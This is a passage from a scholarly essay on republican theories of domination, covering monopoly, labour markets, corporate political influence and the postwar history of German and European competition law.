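Zanitelli (2017), in *Liberdade como não dominação e políticas antitruste*, doubts that monopoly always involves domination and that republicans must favour aggressive antitrust. He defines monopoly power as the power to charge more than the competitive price. For Pettit, an act is an interference only if it makes someone's choices worse, so Zanitelli asks what the monopolist's price should be compared with.

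Suppose a company invents a medicine that costs €10 to make and is worth €100 to a patient, and sells it to her for €60. She is €50 worse off than if competitors sold it at cost, but €40 better off than before the medicine existed. In Pettit's example, a pharmacist who demands an extortionate price interferes with the patient because people already expect to buy medicine at a fair price. Zanitelli sees no reason to assume that people have this expectation about every product, including new ones that have never had competing sellers.

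Large firms raise a similar difficulty. If one big firm makes a product for €7 and sells it for €10, while small producers would have to charge €12 to cover their costs, the big firm's customers pay less than they would in a market of small producers.

These doubts weaken complaints about price more than complaints about dependence. The lamp maker has already built her business around the marketplace, so removing her from it would leave her with worse options than she has now, whatever the right fee is.

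Even where a monopoly does dominate, it may be possible to end the domination without introducing competition. A public agency could set the monopolist's prices, or customers' representatives inside the firm could have a veto over them. If such controls force the firm to respect its customers' interests, its power is no longer arbitrary, although it still has no competitors. Zanitelli thinks this refutes Taylor's claim that competition is essential.

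He also thinks that abolishing monopoly power would cost too much, because patents and differences between products give a great many firms some of it. He therefore argues that republicans should start with essentials such as water, electricity and transport. Pettit's later work gives some support to setting priorities, because it concentrates on "basic liberties", choices that everyone can make at about the same time and that leave people better off in the long run. Buying anything one likes at a competitive price is not a basic liberty, because some people still could not afford it and a market with no monopoly power would have fewer kinds of goods and fewer inventions.

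Taylor replies to such worries that no state fully achieves the rule of law either, and that coming closer to an ideal still helps. But he warns that his reforms have to go together. If a government moved towards perfect competition by weakening unions while employers went on colluding, workers might suffer more domination than before.

### The same clause in every contract

The exit-cost formula also does not capture changes that all companies make together, because it compares one company with the others. Suppose all twenty phone companies add a clause that lets them sell records of where their customers go, and a customer would pay €50 a year to avoid this. She could escape the clause by spending €5 to switch if only one company had it, but since all of them do, switching gains her nothing. Both u and v have fallen by €50, so the formula still puts each company's power over her at only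 €5.

A defender of markets could reasonably reply that if selling the records earns a company only €20 per customer, a rival could drop the clause and charge €30 more. The rival would gain €10 per customer, and each customer would gain €20 before the cost of switching. If the clause earns €60, competition should pass the money on to customers as lower prices, which would more than make up for their loss. So a clause that harms customers more than it benefits companies should survive only if customers overlook it, switching is difficult or the companies have agreed to keep it. Governments can address all three problems without giving up on competition.

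The reply is less convincing about work. Almost every employment contract requires the worker to follow a manager's orders. A few firms have no bosses, but a worker with no savings cannot wait for a vacancy at one, and starting her own takes money.

### Leaving one employer but not all of them

Alex Gourevitch, the historian of the Knights of Labor, criticizes market-friendly republicans by arguing, as the Knights did, that workers without property can leave any particular employer but not all employers. He calls this structural domination because it comes from the way a society distributes and protects property and does not depend on any one boss. Icelliler's *Labor Organizing and Economic Non-Domination* identifies a basic division among republicans on this point. Pettit, Lovett and Taylor treat domination as a relationship between particular parties and want people to be able to leave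 it, while radicals such as Gourevitch think the structure itself has to change.

A worker really has two exit costs. Suppose she earns €2,000 a month, has several similar offers, and would lose €100 by moving to another firm. Leaving her employer costs her €100, but leaving employment costs her €2,000 every month. More competition between employers reduces only the first cost. (It may also raise her pay, which increases the second.)

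Pettit replies that domination needs an agent. In *Republicanism* (1997), he wrote that the dominating party can be a person or a group, but not just a system. Employers who have never organised do not form such a group, so any domination by them is at most virtual.

The critics respond to this in different ways. Cicerchia (2022), in *Structural domination in the labor market*, agrees that Pettit's idea of intentional interference is too narrow, because it overlooks domination that societies produce unintentionally. But she insists that the explanation must include agency, since otherwise nobody could say how the structure persists. Vrousalis (2020), in *The Capitalist Cage*, argues that structural domination involves dominators, the people they dominate, and "regulators", whose roles and norms uphold the relationship. Owners can have collective power over workers without acting together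 or sharing an intention. Suppose a worker quits. Other employers offer her much the same terms, her landlord still wants the rent, and a court will evict her if she does not pay. None of them needs to know about the others. Robert Hale described much the same situation in 1923, although he started from property law.

The agent test does not defeat this complaint, because every job open to the worker puts her under a boss who has a will of his own, even though the labour market has none. Pettit could accept that the structure exposes her to bosses and still say that the bosses are the ones who dominate her. The remaining dispute is over how much domination is left when each boss has only €100 of power over her. He cannot easily bully her, because she would leave, but he can still give her any order that other employers would also give, because she could not escape it by changing jobs. Competition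 therefore protects her well against an unusually bad employer but hardly at all against ordinary ones.

Taylor denies that an employer's ordinary orders are a problem. He compares the worker to a diner who lets the chef choose her sushi. The chef has discretion, but the diner expects to like the result, both understand the limits, and she could have eaten somewhere else. But she could also have eaten at home, and a worker who depends on her wage has no similar fallback. The comparison works for that worker only if she can afford to stop working, which the unconditional income Taylor proposes would let her do. Bryan, in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, argues that reasonable alternatives are not enough, because the way production is organised can also make people depend on others. This resembles Niko Kolodny's objection that someone with a dozen job offers will have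 a boss in all of them.

### Compulsion without a master

Some critics go further and argue that the market dominates everybody, including employers. *Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital* distinguishes this claim from the claim that capitalists as a class dominate workers. Both claims have republican roots. According to Spectre's *Marx's Republican Communism*, a review of Bruno Leipold's *Citizen Marx*, Leipold thinks Marx extended the republican idea of one person's arbitrary power to cover property ownership and impersonal market forces. Roberts's *Marx's Inferno* also connects Marx's theory of capitalism with republican thought. On his reading, people who have to sell to live are at the mercy of countless decisions by strangers, which reach them as prices that nobody has to justify.

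In *Capital*, Marx describes how 26 firms that owned potteries in Staffordshire, including Wedgwood, petitioned in 1863 for a law to limit children's working hours. They said that competition prevented them from doing it voluntarily. An owner who wanted to treat children better could not afford to unless his rivals had to do the same. Taylor considers it a virtue of competitive markets that no participant can influence the price, though he concedes that some readers will think this reduces his argument to absurdity.

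Pettit's requirement that domination involve an agent is more persuasive here. A worker has reason to flatter a boss who can punish her for her opinions, but a fall in the price of teapots hurts outspoken and obedient potters alike. The fear of offending someone is central to the republican objection to domination, and impersonal pressure does not produce it. The owners had a coordination problem that a law could solve, as a ban on cartels does in Vanberg's account. The children did have masters, and competition between those masters made the children worse off. So it seems better to say that market pressure can make domination more severe, and can be unjust in itself, than to say that the market dominates.

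In *Fictitious Freedom*, Klein (2017) objects that republicans look to "anonymous orders", such as the market, to secure freedom. They accept that markets need a state, but they hope that competition and constitutional rules will make organised economic power unnecessary. Klein calls this a "false promise". He relies on Karl Polanyi, who argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that labour, land and money are "fictitious" commodities because nobody produces them for sale. When governments treat them like ordinary goods, people organise to protect themselves, and Polanyi thought this conflict had helped cause Europe's catastrophe.

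Klein therefore wants the state to equalise power among organised groups, so that none can dictate to the others. Taylor and Pettit both reject that approach. If a single employer faces a single union, each can still interfere with the other, and the wage depends on which is stronger. Taylor adds that unions can dominate employers who have to compete. His example is American teachers, whose unions coordinate across states while thousands of separate school districts compete to hire them. Whether this applies more widely depends on how much employers compete, and the recent estimates of their power over wages suggest that many compete less than Taylor assumed.

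### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ mainly in whether they help against one powerful firm or against terms that every firm imposes.

| Remedy | Against one firm that people depend on | Against terms that every firm imposes |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Works if new rivals appear | Works only if the firms had colluded |
| Cheaper switching | Works if there is somewhere to go | Does not help |
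| Basic income | Helps workers more than sellers or customers | Helps people refuse bad jobs |
| Regulation | Works if the regulator stays independent | Can ban the terms |
| Ownership by workers | Replaces the boss, but does not protect customers | Lets workers set their own rules, but prices still limit them |

Taylor relies on the first three. He supports aggressive antitrust, vouchers for workers who need to move, and start-up grants for people who want to work for themselves. He would also end tax breaks that encourage workers to buy houses, because homeowners find it harder to move for a job. More controversially, he would let employers dismiss workers at will and would weaken unions, arguing that job protection and closed shops also reduce competition. Pettit has defended limits on dismissal. According to Zanitelli, Pettit explained in 2014 that he and Taylor do not really disagree,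 because limits on dismissal suit existing, imperfect markets and Taylor's policies suit more ideal ones. That concession matters because governments have to make policy for imperfect markets.

Richard Dagger, another republican, worries that constant moving would break up the communities that help people resist power. Taylor answers that workers would seldom need to leave, because employers would treat them better knowing they could. He adds that moving lets people escape families and neighbours who dominate them. He admits he cannot prove that the gains would outweigh the losses.

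Nien-hê Hsieh thinks workers need a right to contest decisions inside the firm as well as the ability to leave it. Taylor accepts this as a second-best remedy where competition is out of reach, as it may have been in Butte, Montana, where the Anaconda Copper Mining Company dominated the labour market. Elsewhere he fears that it would give too much power to unions or the state. But the clause in the phone contracts shows why some regulation is hard to avoid, since giving customers more companies to choose from will not remove a term they do not notice.

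**Basic income.** In 2007 Pettit called the ability to leave work and live on an unconditional payment from the state "the most effective of all protections" against employers. Suppose the state pays everyone €800 a month. A worker who earns €2,000 now has €2,800 if she works and €800 if she does not, so quitting still costs her €2,000, before any change in taxes. But she can now quit without going hungry. The exit-cost formula does not capture this because it treats every euro as equally important. An €800 benefit paid only to people without work would reduce the cost of leaving to €1,200, but it would not help her if the state refused to pay people who had quit.

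The best evidence so far is not encouraging. Vivalt and colleagues (2024) studied an experiment in which 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group received $50 a month. The first group worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group but did not end up in better jobs. The experiment was an imperfect test of Pettit's argument because the payments were temporary and went to few of any employer's workers, so employers had little reason to improve conditions. A permanent income for everyone might have more effect, but paying €800 a month to 50 million adults would cost €480 billion a year.

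**Ownership.** If the wrong lies in having to work for people who own what one needs, the most direct remedy is to change who owns it. This is why Gourevitch takes the cooperative ideal of the Knights of Labor seriously. Members of a cooperative still take orders, but they can vote out the people who give them. They have no such control over the market price of what they sell. Fagor, a worker-owned Spanish maker of household appliances in the Mondragon group of cooperatives, went bankrupt in 2013 after Spain's housing crash ruined its market. Other cooperatives in the group found new jobs for many of its members.

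## Does economic power turn into political power?

Antitrust, regulation and a basic income all need a government willing to adopt and enforce them, and firms that would lose from these policies can try to stop it from doing so. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, the Chicago economist Zingales (2017) warns of a "Medici vicious circle", in which a firm uses money to gain political power and then uses that power to make more money. He names it after the banking family that took over the republic of Florence.

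The East India Company shows how long wealth and political privilege can sustain each other. It received a 15-year monopoly in 1600. When Parliament later chartered a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought a large enough stake in it to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury 3.2 million pounds, and the government renewed the monopoly. The company kept the last part of that monopoly, the tea trade, until 1833.

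### How firms influence governments

Lobbying and campaign donations are the easiest kinds of influence to measure. Lobbyists bring officials information and draft laws, while donations help friendly candidates win. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti 2024) reports that businesses paid for 87 per cent of American lobbying in 2019, but supplied only 36 per cent of the money that political action committees (PACs), which collect and donate campaign funds, gave in the 2018 elections.

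Regulators may also come to serve the industry they supervise. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. He pointed out that the board licensing American airlines had not admitted a new major carrier since 1938. The hope of a later job can influence officials without a bribe. As Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin worked to change a banking law that stood in the way of Citigroup's merger with an insurer. He left office in July 1999, and in October Citigroup hired him for 15 million dollars a year. The timing does not prove that he acted for the job, since he may have favoured the change anyway. But Zingales observes that only a firm that looks sure to last can credibly promise future work, so a powerful firm can have influence without spending anything.

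In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that businesses can influence governments without lobbying, because politicians need them to invest and hire but cannot order them to. If a new tax makes investment less profitable, owners cut back and voters blame the government. A thousand small firms can have this effect without coordinating, so breaking up large firms would not remove it. A large firm can also bargain with governments. In 2013 Washington State granted tax breaks worth an estimated $8.7 billion while Boeing was deciding where to build a new airliner. But governments have often passed environmental and labour laws that business opposed, and a firm that depends on a local mine or local customers cannot easily leave.

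Firms can influence what officials and voters know by owning newspapers, paying for research or keeping secrets. DuPont contaminated the water near its factory in West Virginia and avoided liability for more than 30 years by using trade secret law to withhold information.

Finally, firms and rulers can exchange favours, and the ruler may start the exchange. *Political influence and corporate profits* (2026), a study of Hungarian firms, describes how a government with few checks on its power gave selected groups regulatory privileges. Markets became more concentrated, and profits rose in farming, construction and finance. Zingales warns that an overly strong state will expropriate firms, and he wants neither side to dominate the other. AIER, a free-market research institute, is therefore not quite fair when it complains that he overlooks the risk of governments taking control of companies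 in all but name.

### Why a few large firms organise more easily

Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large ones. Suppose an industry could gain $10 million a year from a tariff by spending $1 million on lobbying. A firm with half the industry's sales would gain $5 million, so it would pay for the whole campaign itself. If a thousand equal firms shared the market, each would gain $10,000 and would rather let the others pay. The tariff might cost 100 million shoppers 15 cents each, so hardly any of them would even write a letter opposing it.

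Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson thought they did so mainly by offering members extra benefits, such as the cheap insurance that farmers could get through their associations. Thousands of car dealers have persuaded many American states to stop carmakers from selling directly to the public. An industry of small firms can therefore have great political power, though it has to overcome the difficulty of organising, which a monopolist does not face.

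Cowgill and colleagues add that rivals who lobby successfully will compete away part of what they win. In an example of their model with invented numbers, two firms make a product for 1 dollar a unit. The price starts at 13 dollars and falls by 1 dollar for every million units they put on the market. A tariff on a foreign substitute would raise the price by 3 dollars at any volume.

| | Profit without the tariff | Profit with the tariff | Gain |
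|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the two rivals | $16 million | $25 million | $9 million |
| Both rivals together | $32 million | $50 million | $18 million |
| One merged firm | $36 million | $56.25 million | $20.25 million |

If winning the tariff costs 10 million dollars in lobbying, neither rival would pay for it alone, but the merged firm would, mainly because it does not have to share the gain. It also gains 2.25 million dollars more than the two rivals would together, because it has no competitors.

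The economists Steven Callander, Dana Foarta and Takuo Sugaya modeled in 2022 how a politician who wants firms' support would treat them. In the model, market power brings political power, which then protects the market power, much as in Zingales's circle. But a firm that no rival could threaten has no reason to support the politician in return for protection, so the politician preserves enough competition that the firm still needs it. Customers still get less competition and innovation than they could have had. If the model is right, the survival of a few competitors does not show that a dominant firm lacks political influence.

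### Lobbying after mergers

Cowgill and colleagues tested their theory on American companies from 1999 to 2017. They treated firms that later merged as a single unit from the start, so that combining two lobbying budgets would not look like an increase. They compared political spending before and after each merger, allowing for other trends. They also compared firms that were more and less exposed to economy-wide waves of mergers, which a single firm's lobbying plans are unlikely to cause.

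By both methods, the average merger led to $70,000 to $180,000 more lobbying every half-year, an increase of 15 to 35 per cent. Campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000, and in some versions of the analysis the rise could be due to chance. Mergers also made firms slightly more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team, and firms that had one lobbied in 87 per cent of later half-years. There was little sign that firms lobbied more before a merger, as they would have if they mainly wanted to get it approved.

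In a 2023 comparison of whole industries, Nolan McCarty and Sepehr Shahshahani did not find a strong relationship between economic concentration and the concentration of lobbying. A merger can still make the firms involved lobby more, even if this explains little of the difference in lobbying between industries such as steel and software.

Neither study shows that the firms got the laws they wanted, and the sums are tiny compared with what governments can give away. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why there was so little money in American politics and reviewed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress. In about three quarters of the tests, campaign contributions had no significant effect or seemed to make legislators vote against the donors' interests. They concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics and do not expect a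 return.

Zingales replies that firms need to spend little when the people who would lose are as disorganised as Olson's shoppers. He adds that nobody would measure a Mafia boss's power by the bribes he pays, because a good threat rarely has to be carried out. He would look at results instead, and points out that Congress kept extending copyright whenever Disney's rights to Mickey Mouse were about to expire. But the earliest Mickey Mouse films entered the public domain in January 2024, although Disney was far larger then than in 1998, when Congress last extended copyright. Zingales is right to look at results, because spending figures alone can never prove him wrong if small sums can count as a sign of power as easily as large ones.

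### Whose wishes become law?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy changes that American pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each one happened within four years. They estimated support for each change among people in the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, and recorded the positions of major interest groups. In their 2014 statistical model, which included all three, the estimated influence was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups, and 0.03 for people in the middle. Journalists, though not Gilens and Page, concluded that America was an oligarchy.

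The influence of the affluent and the middle-income group is hard to separate because they mostly want the same things. Their support for the policies correlates at 0.94, or 0.78 after correcting for survey error. Bashir (2015) simulated data in which the middle had a true influence of 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. Gilens and Page's method still estimated the middle's influence at practically zero in over a fifth of the trials. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, looked only at the 185 proposals on which majorities of the two groups disagreed. The affluent got their way on 98 and the middle on 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

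*The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (Gilens 2015) responds to findings that middle-income people get what they want by arguing that this may happen only because richer people want the same things. A republican would find little comfort in this, because citizens who get what they want only while the powerful happen to agree resemble the slaves of a kindly master.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, criticises another of Gilens's methods, that of studying only policies that rich and poor people supported to clearly different degrees. Suppose policies that the rich like better pass more often, for whatever reason, but support from the poor improves the chances of both those policies and the ones the poor like better.

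| | 30% of the poor in favour | 70% of the poor in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Policies the rich like better | 40% pass | 50% pass |
| Policies the poor like better | 20% pass | 30% pass |

Policies that few poor people support will mostly be ones the rich like better, and policies that many poor people support will mostly be ones the poor like better. If the split is three to one in each group, and support from the poor raises every policy's chances by 10 points, 35 per cent of the policies in both groups could still pass. Support from the poor would then seem to make no difference. When Enns simulated data in which rich and poor had equal influence, Gilens's method produced almost exactly the results Gilens had reported.

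Enns finds that rich and poor have such similar preferences that the data could also fit a government that listened only to the rich, so he does not conclude that the two groups have equal influence. When he treated the public as one group, public opinion and business groups both predicted policy, and he could not tell which mattered more. He also points out that a family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might make together. The dispute therefore leaves open how much influence billionaires have.

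### Big business and Hitler

After the Second World War, many Americans thought Nazi Germany showed that concentrated industry could lead to dictatorship. In 1949 Congressman Emanuel Celler read out a report claiming that German monopolies had "brought Hitler to power", and the next year Congress tightened the law on mergers. The historian Henry Ashby Turner checked the claim against company archives in *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985). He found that most large firms gave far more money to Hitler's conservative rivals than to the Nazi party, which raised most of its funds from membership dues and admission fees to its meetings. A few magnates, such as the steelmaker Fritz Thyssen, did support the Nazis.

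Crane (2020), in *Fascism and Monopoly*, agrees that big business mostly did not back Hitler before he became chancellor on 30 January 1933. But he argues that concentrated industry helped Hitler turn that office into a dictatorship. His main example is IG Farben, whose history he also told in *Antitrust and Democracy* (Crane 2018). Germany's leading chemical firms formed two cartels in 1904, combined them in 1916 and merged to form Farben in 1925. Farben at first kept its distance from the Nazis because it feared for its business abroad.

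In February 1933 Hitler told a group of industrialists that private enterprise could not survive in a democracy, and Hermann Göring asked them for money. A week later, on 27 February, IG Farben paid the Nazi Party 400,000 marks, which Crane describes as by far the largest gift from any firm. Hitler was already chancellor, so the gift did not help him into office. But he had no majority in parliament, and the last election in which other parties could stand was six days away, so the money came early enough to help him get rid of his opponents.

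In "Betting on Hitler" (2008), the economists Thomas Ferguson and Hans-Joachim Voth found that about one in seven listed German firms, including many of the largest, had substantial links to the Nazis. Between January and March 1933, these firms' shares did 5 to 8 per cent better than those of other firms. Investors evidently expected the new government to reward firms linked to the Nazis. The share prices show what a connection was worth once Hitler was chancellor, but they cannot show that the firms had put him there.

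Farben clearly served the dictatorship afterwards. It dismissed its Jewish managers, worked closely with the army on rearmament, took over chemical companies in conquered countries and ran a factory at Auschwitz with slave labour. By the late 1930s it made all of Germany's synthetic rubber and nearly two thirds of its explosives. Crane explains that such a firm was so useful to Hitler because an understanding with a few Farben managers gave him money, newspapers and influence over an entire industry in 1933, when he did not yet have a secure hold on the army, the civil service or the churches.

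It is less clear that Hitler needed concentrated industry. Farben was smaller than General Motors, U.S. Steel and Standard Oil of New Jersey, none of which helped end American democracy. A ruler who controls the police can also force small firms to obey, though dealing with thousands of them takes longer. Concentration probably made Hitler's work quicker and easier after other protections had failed.

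Crane thinks an ordinary consumer welfare standard would have stopped Farben, because it would have forbidden the cartels and the merger of 1925. He is probably right that such a law would have forbidden them, but German governments of the time tolerated cartels and might not have enforced it. The standard would also do little about a company that became dominant lawfully through better technology. The economist Mordecai Kurz considers technology the main source of market power today, and in *Private Power and Democracy's Decline* he treats such power as a threat to democracy.

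### Market share, size or personal wealth?

Merger control reduces firms' political power only if that power comes from their market share or their size. The merger study gives some support to both explanations. Lobbying rose more when the merging firms were in the same industry and when they were large, but most mergers increase both size and market share. Zingales observes, however, that the main employer in a town has great political influence there even if it sells everything in a competitive market elsewhere. A competition authority would find no monopoly in the employer's product market, though it might find one in the local labour market. A limit on firm size, such as Simons proposed, or stricter lobbying rules might reduce the employer's influence.

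Neither remedy does much about personal fortunes. Most large corporations avoid taking sides in elections because they do not want to offend half their customers, so rich individuals matter more. Elon Musk spent roughly $290 million on the 2024 American elections, according to federal filings. President Trump then let him lead an effort to cut government spending, although Musk's companies held large government contracts. Breaking up those companies would have left him with shares in all the pieces. John D. Rockefeller grew richer after the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil.

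The AI industry's political spending combines corporate money with personal wealth. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, while the much larger Meta reported $24.4 million. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in pledges, to oppose candidates who want strict rules on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. These companies compete hard, so monopoly cannot explain why they spend so much. Their disagreement may limit what either side can achieve, but citizens without millions to spend have no comparable way to take part.

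Limits on campaign spending would deal with personal and corporate money in politics more directly than antitrust. In the United States, the Supreme Court has blocked such limits, ruling in 1976 that people may spend as much of their own money as they like on independent campaigning and extending this right to corporations in 2010. Canada bars companies from giving to federal parties and limits individuals to giving each party less than 2,000 Canadian dollars a year.

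## How Germany turned the argument into law, 1945 to the present

The Allies who occupied Germany in 1945 held its cartels partly responsible for Hitler. At Potsdam that August they agreed to end the "excessive concentration of economic power" in Germany as soon as they could. West Germany, which came closer than any other country has to trying out the ordoliberal programme, later wrote its own competition law. Franz Böhm, a founder of the Freiburg School, sat on the parliamentary committee that worked on it.

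### The occupiers' attempt

The American military government set up a Decartelization Branch in December 1945, which had 94 lawyers and investigators at its peak. Crane (2023), in *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing*, quotes its instruction to teach Germans that political democracy "cannot long survive the disappearance of economic democracy". The Branch planned to eliminate giant firms but leave plants that needed to be large for technical reasons. In early 1947 the Americans and the British issued laws against cartels and excessive concentration, and the French soon issued a similar one. The American law told officials to examine any firm with more than 10,000 employees.

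The Branch identified about 70 targets besides IG Farben, the chemical company that had served the Nazi regime, but Farben was its only major success. The Allies seized the company in 1945 and took until the early 1950s to divide its western plants among BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and some smaller firms.

General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, wanted German industry working again. When the head of the Branch proposed breaking up makers of ball bearings and locomotives, Clay answered that the aim was to get Germany "off the back of the American taxpayer". The previous head, James Martin, had resigned in 1947 and accused American corporations of protecting their German business partners. Clay denied the accusation. John Stedman, the secretary of an official inquiry into the programme, also blamed the other occupying powers for giving it little support and noted that few Germans wanted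 it. A reorganisation in 1949 effectively closed the Branch.

Other Allied programmes split up the three largest banks and the big steel groups, but all three banks had reunited by 1958, and many of the steel companies merged again. The main Farben successors stayed apart and grew into some of the world's largest chemical companies. West German democracy survived all this, which is weak evidence against the Branch's claim that democracy needs a deconcentrated economy. The evidence is weak because the country also had a new constitution, Allied troops and a long boom to keep it stable.

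### A statute that took eight years

Many Germans wanted public ownership of big industry rather than more competition. Hewitt argues in *Monopoly Menace* (2024) that Hesse, Baden and North Rhine-Westphalia would have taken industries into public ownership if the American military government had not vetoed it. On her account, West Germany instead got competition law and seats for workers on the boards of coal and steel companies.

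In 1949 a group of experts, including Böhm, drafted a strict law under the official Paul Josten. The Josten Draft banned cartels and provided for a monopoly office that could break up companies. Cole and Hartmann point out in *Ordoliberalism* (2023) that the draft also adopted Leonhard Miksch's as-if rule, which required holders of economic power to behave as they would under effective competition.

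Industry fought the plan for years. The Federation of German Industries wanted the law to allow cartels and let officials act only against abuses, as the 1923 decree had done. Ludwig Erhard, the economics minister and an ally of the Freiburg School, insisted on a general ban on cartels. While they argued, German courts had to apply the Allied rules. The University of Bayreuth's research project *Regulation of Competition in the Economic Miracle* finds that companies often won in court where the rules left room for interpretation, and that a settled cartel practice had developed well before 1957.

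Parliament passed the Act Against Restraints of Competition, known as the GWB, in July 1957. It took effect on 1 January 1958, the same day as the treaty that founded the European Economic Community. Section 1 made agreements between competitors "ineffective" if they influenced production or the market by restraining competition. Courts could no longer enforce a cartel's penalties, as the Imperial Court had done for the Saxon pulp makers. Rothbard's side would only have refused to enforce such agreements, but the Act also allowed fines for firms that acted on them.

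Parliament then added many exceptions, which Kronstein (1958), in *"Cartels" Under the New German Cartel Statute*, explained to American lawyers:

- Farming, banking, insurance, energy and transport were wholly or partly exempt.
- A new authority, the Federal Cartel Office, could license cartels that helped an industry through a slump, made it more efficient, or regulated exports or imports.
- The economics minister could license any other cartel in an emergency.
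- Makers of branded goods could fix the prices that shops charged. By the end of 1970 they had registered such prices for about 172,000 articles.

Kronstein feared that the efficiency exception would protect traditional cartels. In May 1957 the economics ministry had licensed such a cartel under similar wording. It covered 70 per cent of the country's stoneware producers, who sold through a joint agency at uniform prices and divided up the orders. A producer who sold 1,000 marks' worth of goods through anyone else had to pay a penalty of 3,000 marks. The Saxon pulp makers had run much the same scheme 60 years earlier.

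The 1957 Act allowed dominant firms, and the Cartel Office could act only if they abused their position. The government's bill had required permission for mergers that might create a dominant firm, and a government official had warned the committee that without this requirement firms would evade the cartel ban by merging. The final Act only required companies to report large mergers. Parliament thus treated cartels and mergers very differently, without settling the question Rothbard put to Böhm's side of how the two differ.

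### What Böhm and Erhard wanted by then

Cole and Hartmann read the committee's minutes and concluded that many English-speaking scholars had wrongly believed that the ordoliberals wanted to prohibit dominant firms. Böhm had called for "pitiless de-concentration" in the 1940s. But he told the committee that technology often determines a firm's best size, and that the law could not forbid a firm to reach that size even if it then dominated part of a market. He worried more that such a firm would shut out newcomers than that it would overcharge its customers. Erhard said the law should stop firms from abusing market power but not take that power away, since a firm could gain it by performing better. According to the minutes, nobody on the committee wanted to prohibit dominance.

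Critics also accuse ordoliberals of condemning contracts for their form and ignoring their effects. When one member wanted to exempt small firms' purchasing cooperatives, Böhm replied that a contract's content mattered, not its legal form, and that the ban would not apply to cooperatives with no influence on the market. Some members did want the Act to list specific abuses, but mainly because they feared that an authority with broad discretion would start directing the economy.

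Cole and Hartmann found no sign in the debates that anyone still wanted the as-if rule. Böhm said that acting strongly against exclusive contracts and encouraging new competitors would do more than supervising dominant firms.

The minutes are good evidence on dominance, because Böhm and Erhard both stated their views. They are weaker evidence on the as-if rule, since people can leave a subject out of a discussion without having rejected it. Böhm was also one politician among many and may not have asked for everything he wanted. But he argued for other proposals that had little chance. He opposed a general clause that would let a state authority exempt cartels from the ban, because interested firms would pressure the authority, and the committee outvoted him. In a separate debate, he wanted to stop the economics minister from intervening in the Cartel Office's individual cases, recalling that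 a Weimar minister had intervened in cartel cases only twice, both times under pressure. He also objected that the exempt industries would be privileged over the others, and he wanted the Act to cover firms that had economic power without being dominant.

Böhm and Erhard accepted dominant firms and so gave up Eucken's idea that economic power is itself the danger. In republican terms, the Act left a dominant firm able to interfere with people who depended on it, but an authority that punished abuse could at least reduce the firm's impunity.

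### Did ordoliberals shape Europe's rules?

The European treaty's two main competition rules are now Article 101, which prohibits restrictive agreements between firms, and Article 102, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The American scholar David Gerber argued in the 1990s that both closely followed ordoliberal thought, which German negotiators had brought to the talks. In 2009 Pinar Akman argued that he had exaggerated, using drafting papers that had since become public. She found that the drafters cared mostly about efficiency. She also thought Article 102 could not be ordoliberal because it permits dominance.

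Cole and Hartmann's findings undermine her second reason, because by 1957 leading ordoliberals also wanted to permit dominance and punish abuse. But this means only that German influence on Article 102 was possible. Evidence from the treaty negotiations would be needed to show that it happened.

Chirita (2014), in *A legal-historical review of the EU competition rules*, starts with the coal and steel treaty of 1951. A German proposal for that treaty covered "contracts" made for a common purpose that restrained competition and influenced production or the market, wording very close to section 1 of the GWB. The French wanted to cover "any agreements", and their broader approach prevailed. An American lawyer, Robert Bowie, reportedly drafted two of the treaty's articles. According to Hewitt, the French insisted on rules against cartels and concentration because they feared domination by the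 Ruhr's coal and steel companies. Chirita also finds that the drafters wanted competition to serve several purposes, including higher productivity, better prices and quality for consumers, and protection for producers against unfair practices. This partly supports Akman on efficiency, but makes it hard to say that efficiency was the only goal.

The difference in wording mattered after several makers of aniline dyes raised their prices together in the 1960s. Both the European Commission and the Cartel Office fined them. The Commission could rely on a European ban on "concerted practices", but Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1970 that section 1 covered only contracts. Parliament closed the gap in 1973 by banning concerted practices too. Heil and Vorbrugg report in *Anti-Trust Law in West Germany* that the ruling was widely unpopular with the public, partly because it contradicted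 the European decision.

Gerber was probably right that German ideas influenced the treaty, but nobody has shown that they shaped it more than French or American ones did. In the dyes case, the influence clearly ran from Europe to Germany.

### Mergers and the return of as-if

The 1973 amendments gave the Cartel Office the power to block mergers. By then the government considered concentration a more serious problem than cartels. The law now presumed that a firm was dominant if it had a third of its market and annual sales above 250 million marks. It also ended price-fixing for branded goods, except for publications.

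The same year, the Cartel Office investigated Braun for raising the wholesale price of its electric shavers. Kurt Markert, the official in charge, argued that a dominant firm abuses its position when it achieves results that it almost certainly could not have achieved under substantial competition. His argument revived the as-if rule, which Parliament had not included in the Act it passed 16 years earlier. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* objected that the office was turning a law that protected private enterprise into price control.

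Hayek's warning about missing knowledge proved accurate in the next big case. In 1974 the office ordered the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche to cut the price of the tranquilliser Valium by 40 per cent, but the Federal Court of Justice finally rejected the order in 1980 for lack of a sound comparison. Parliament nevertheless wrote the as-if test into the GWB that year. Under this test, a dominant firm may not demand prices or terms that differ from those that would very likely result from effective competition, and officials must look at comparable markets where competition exists.

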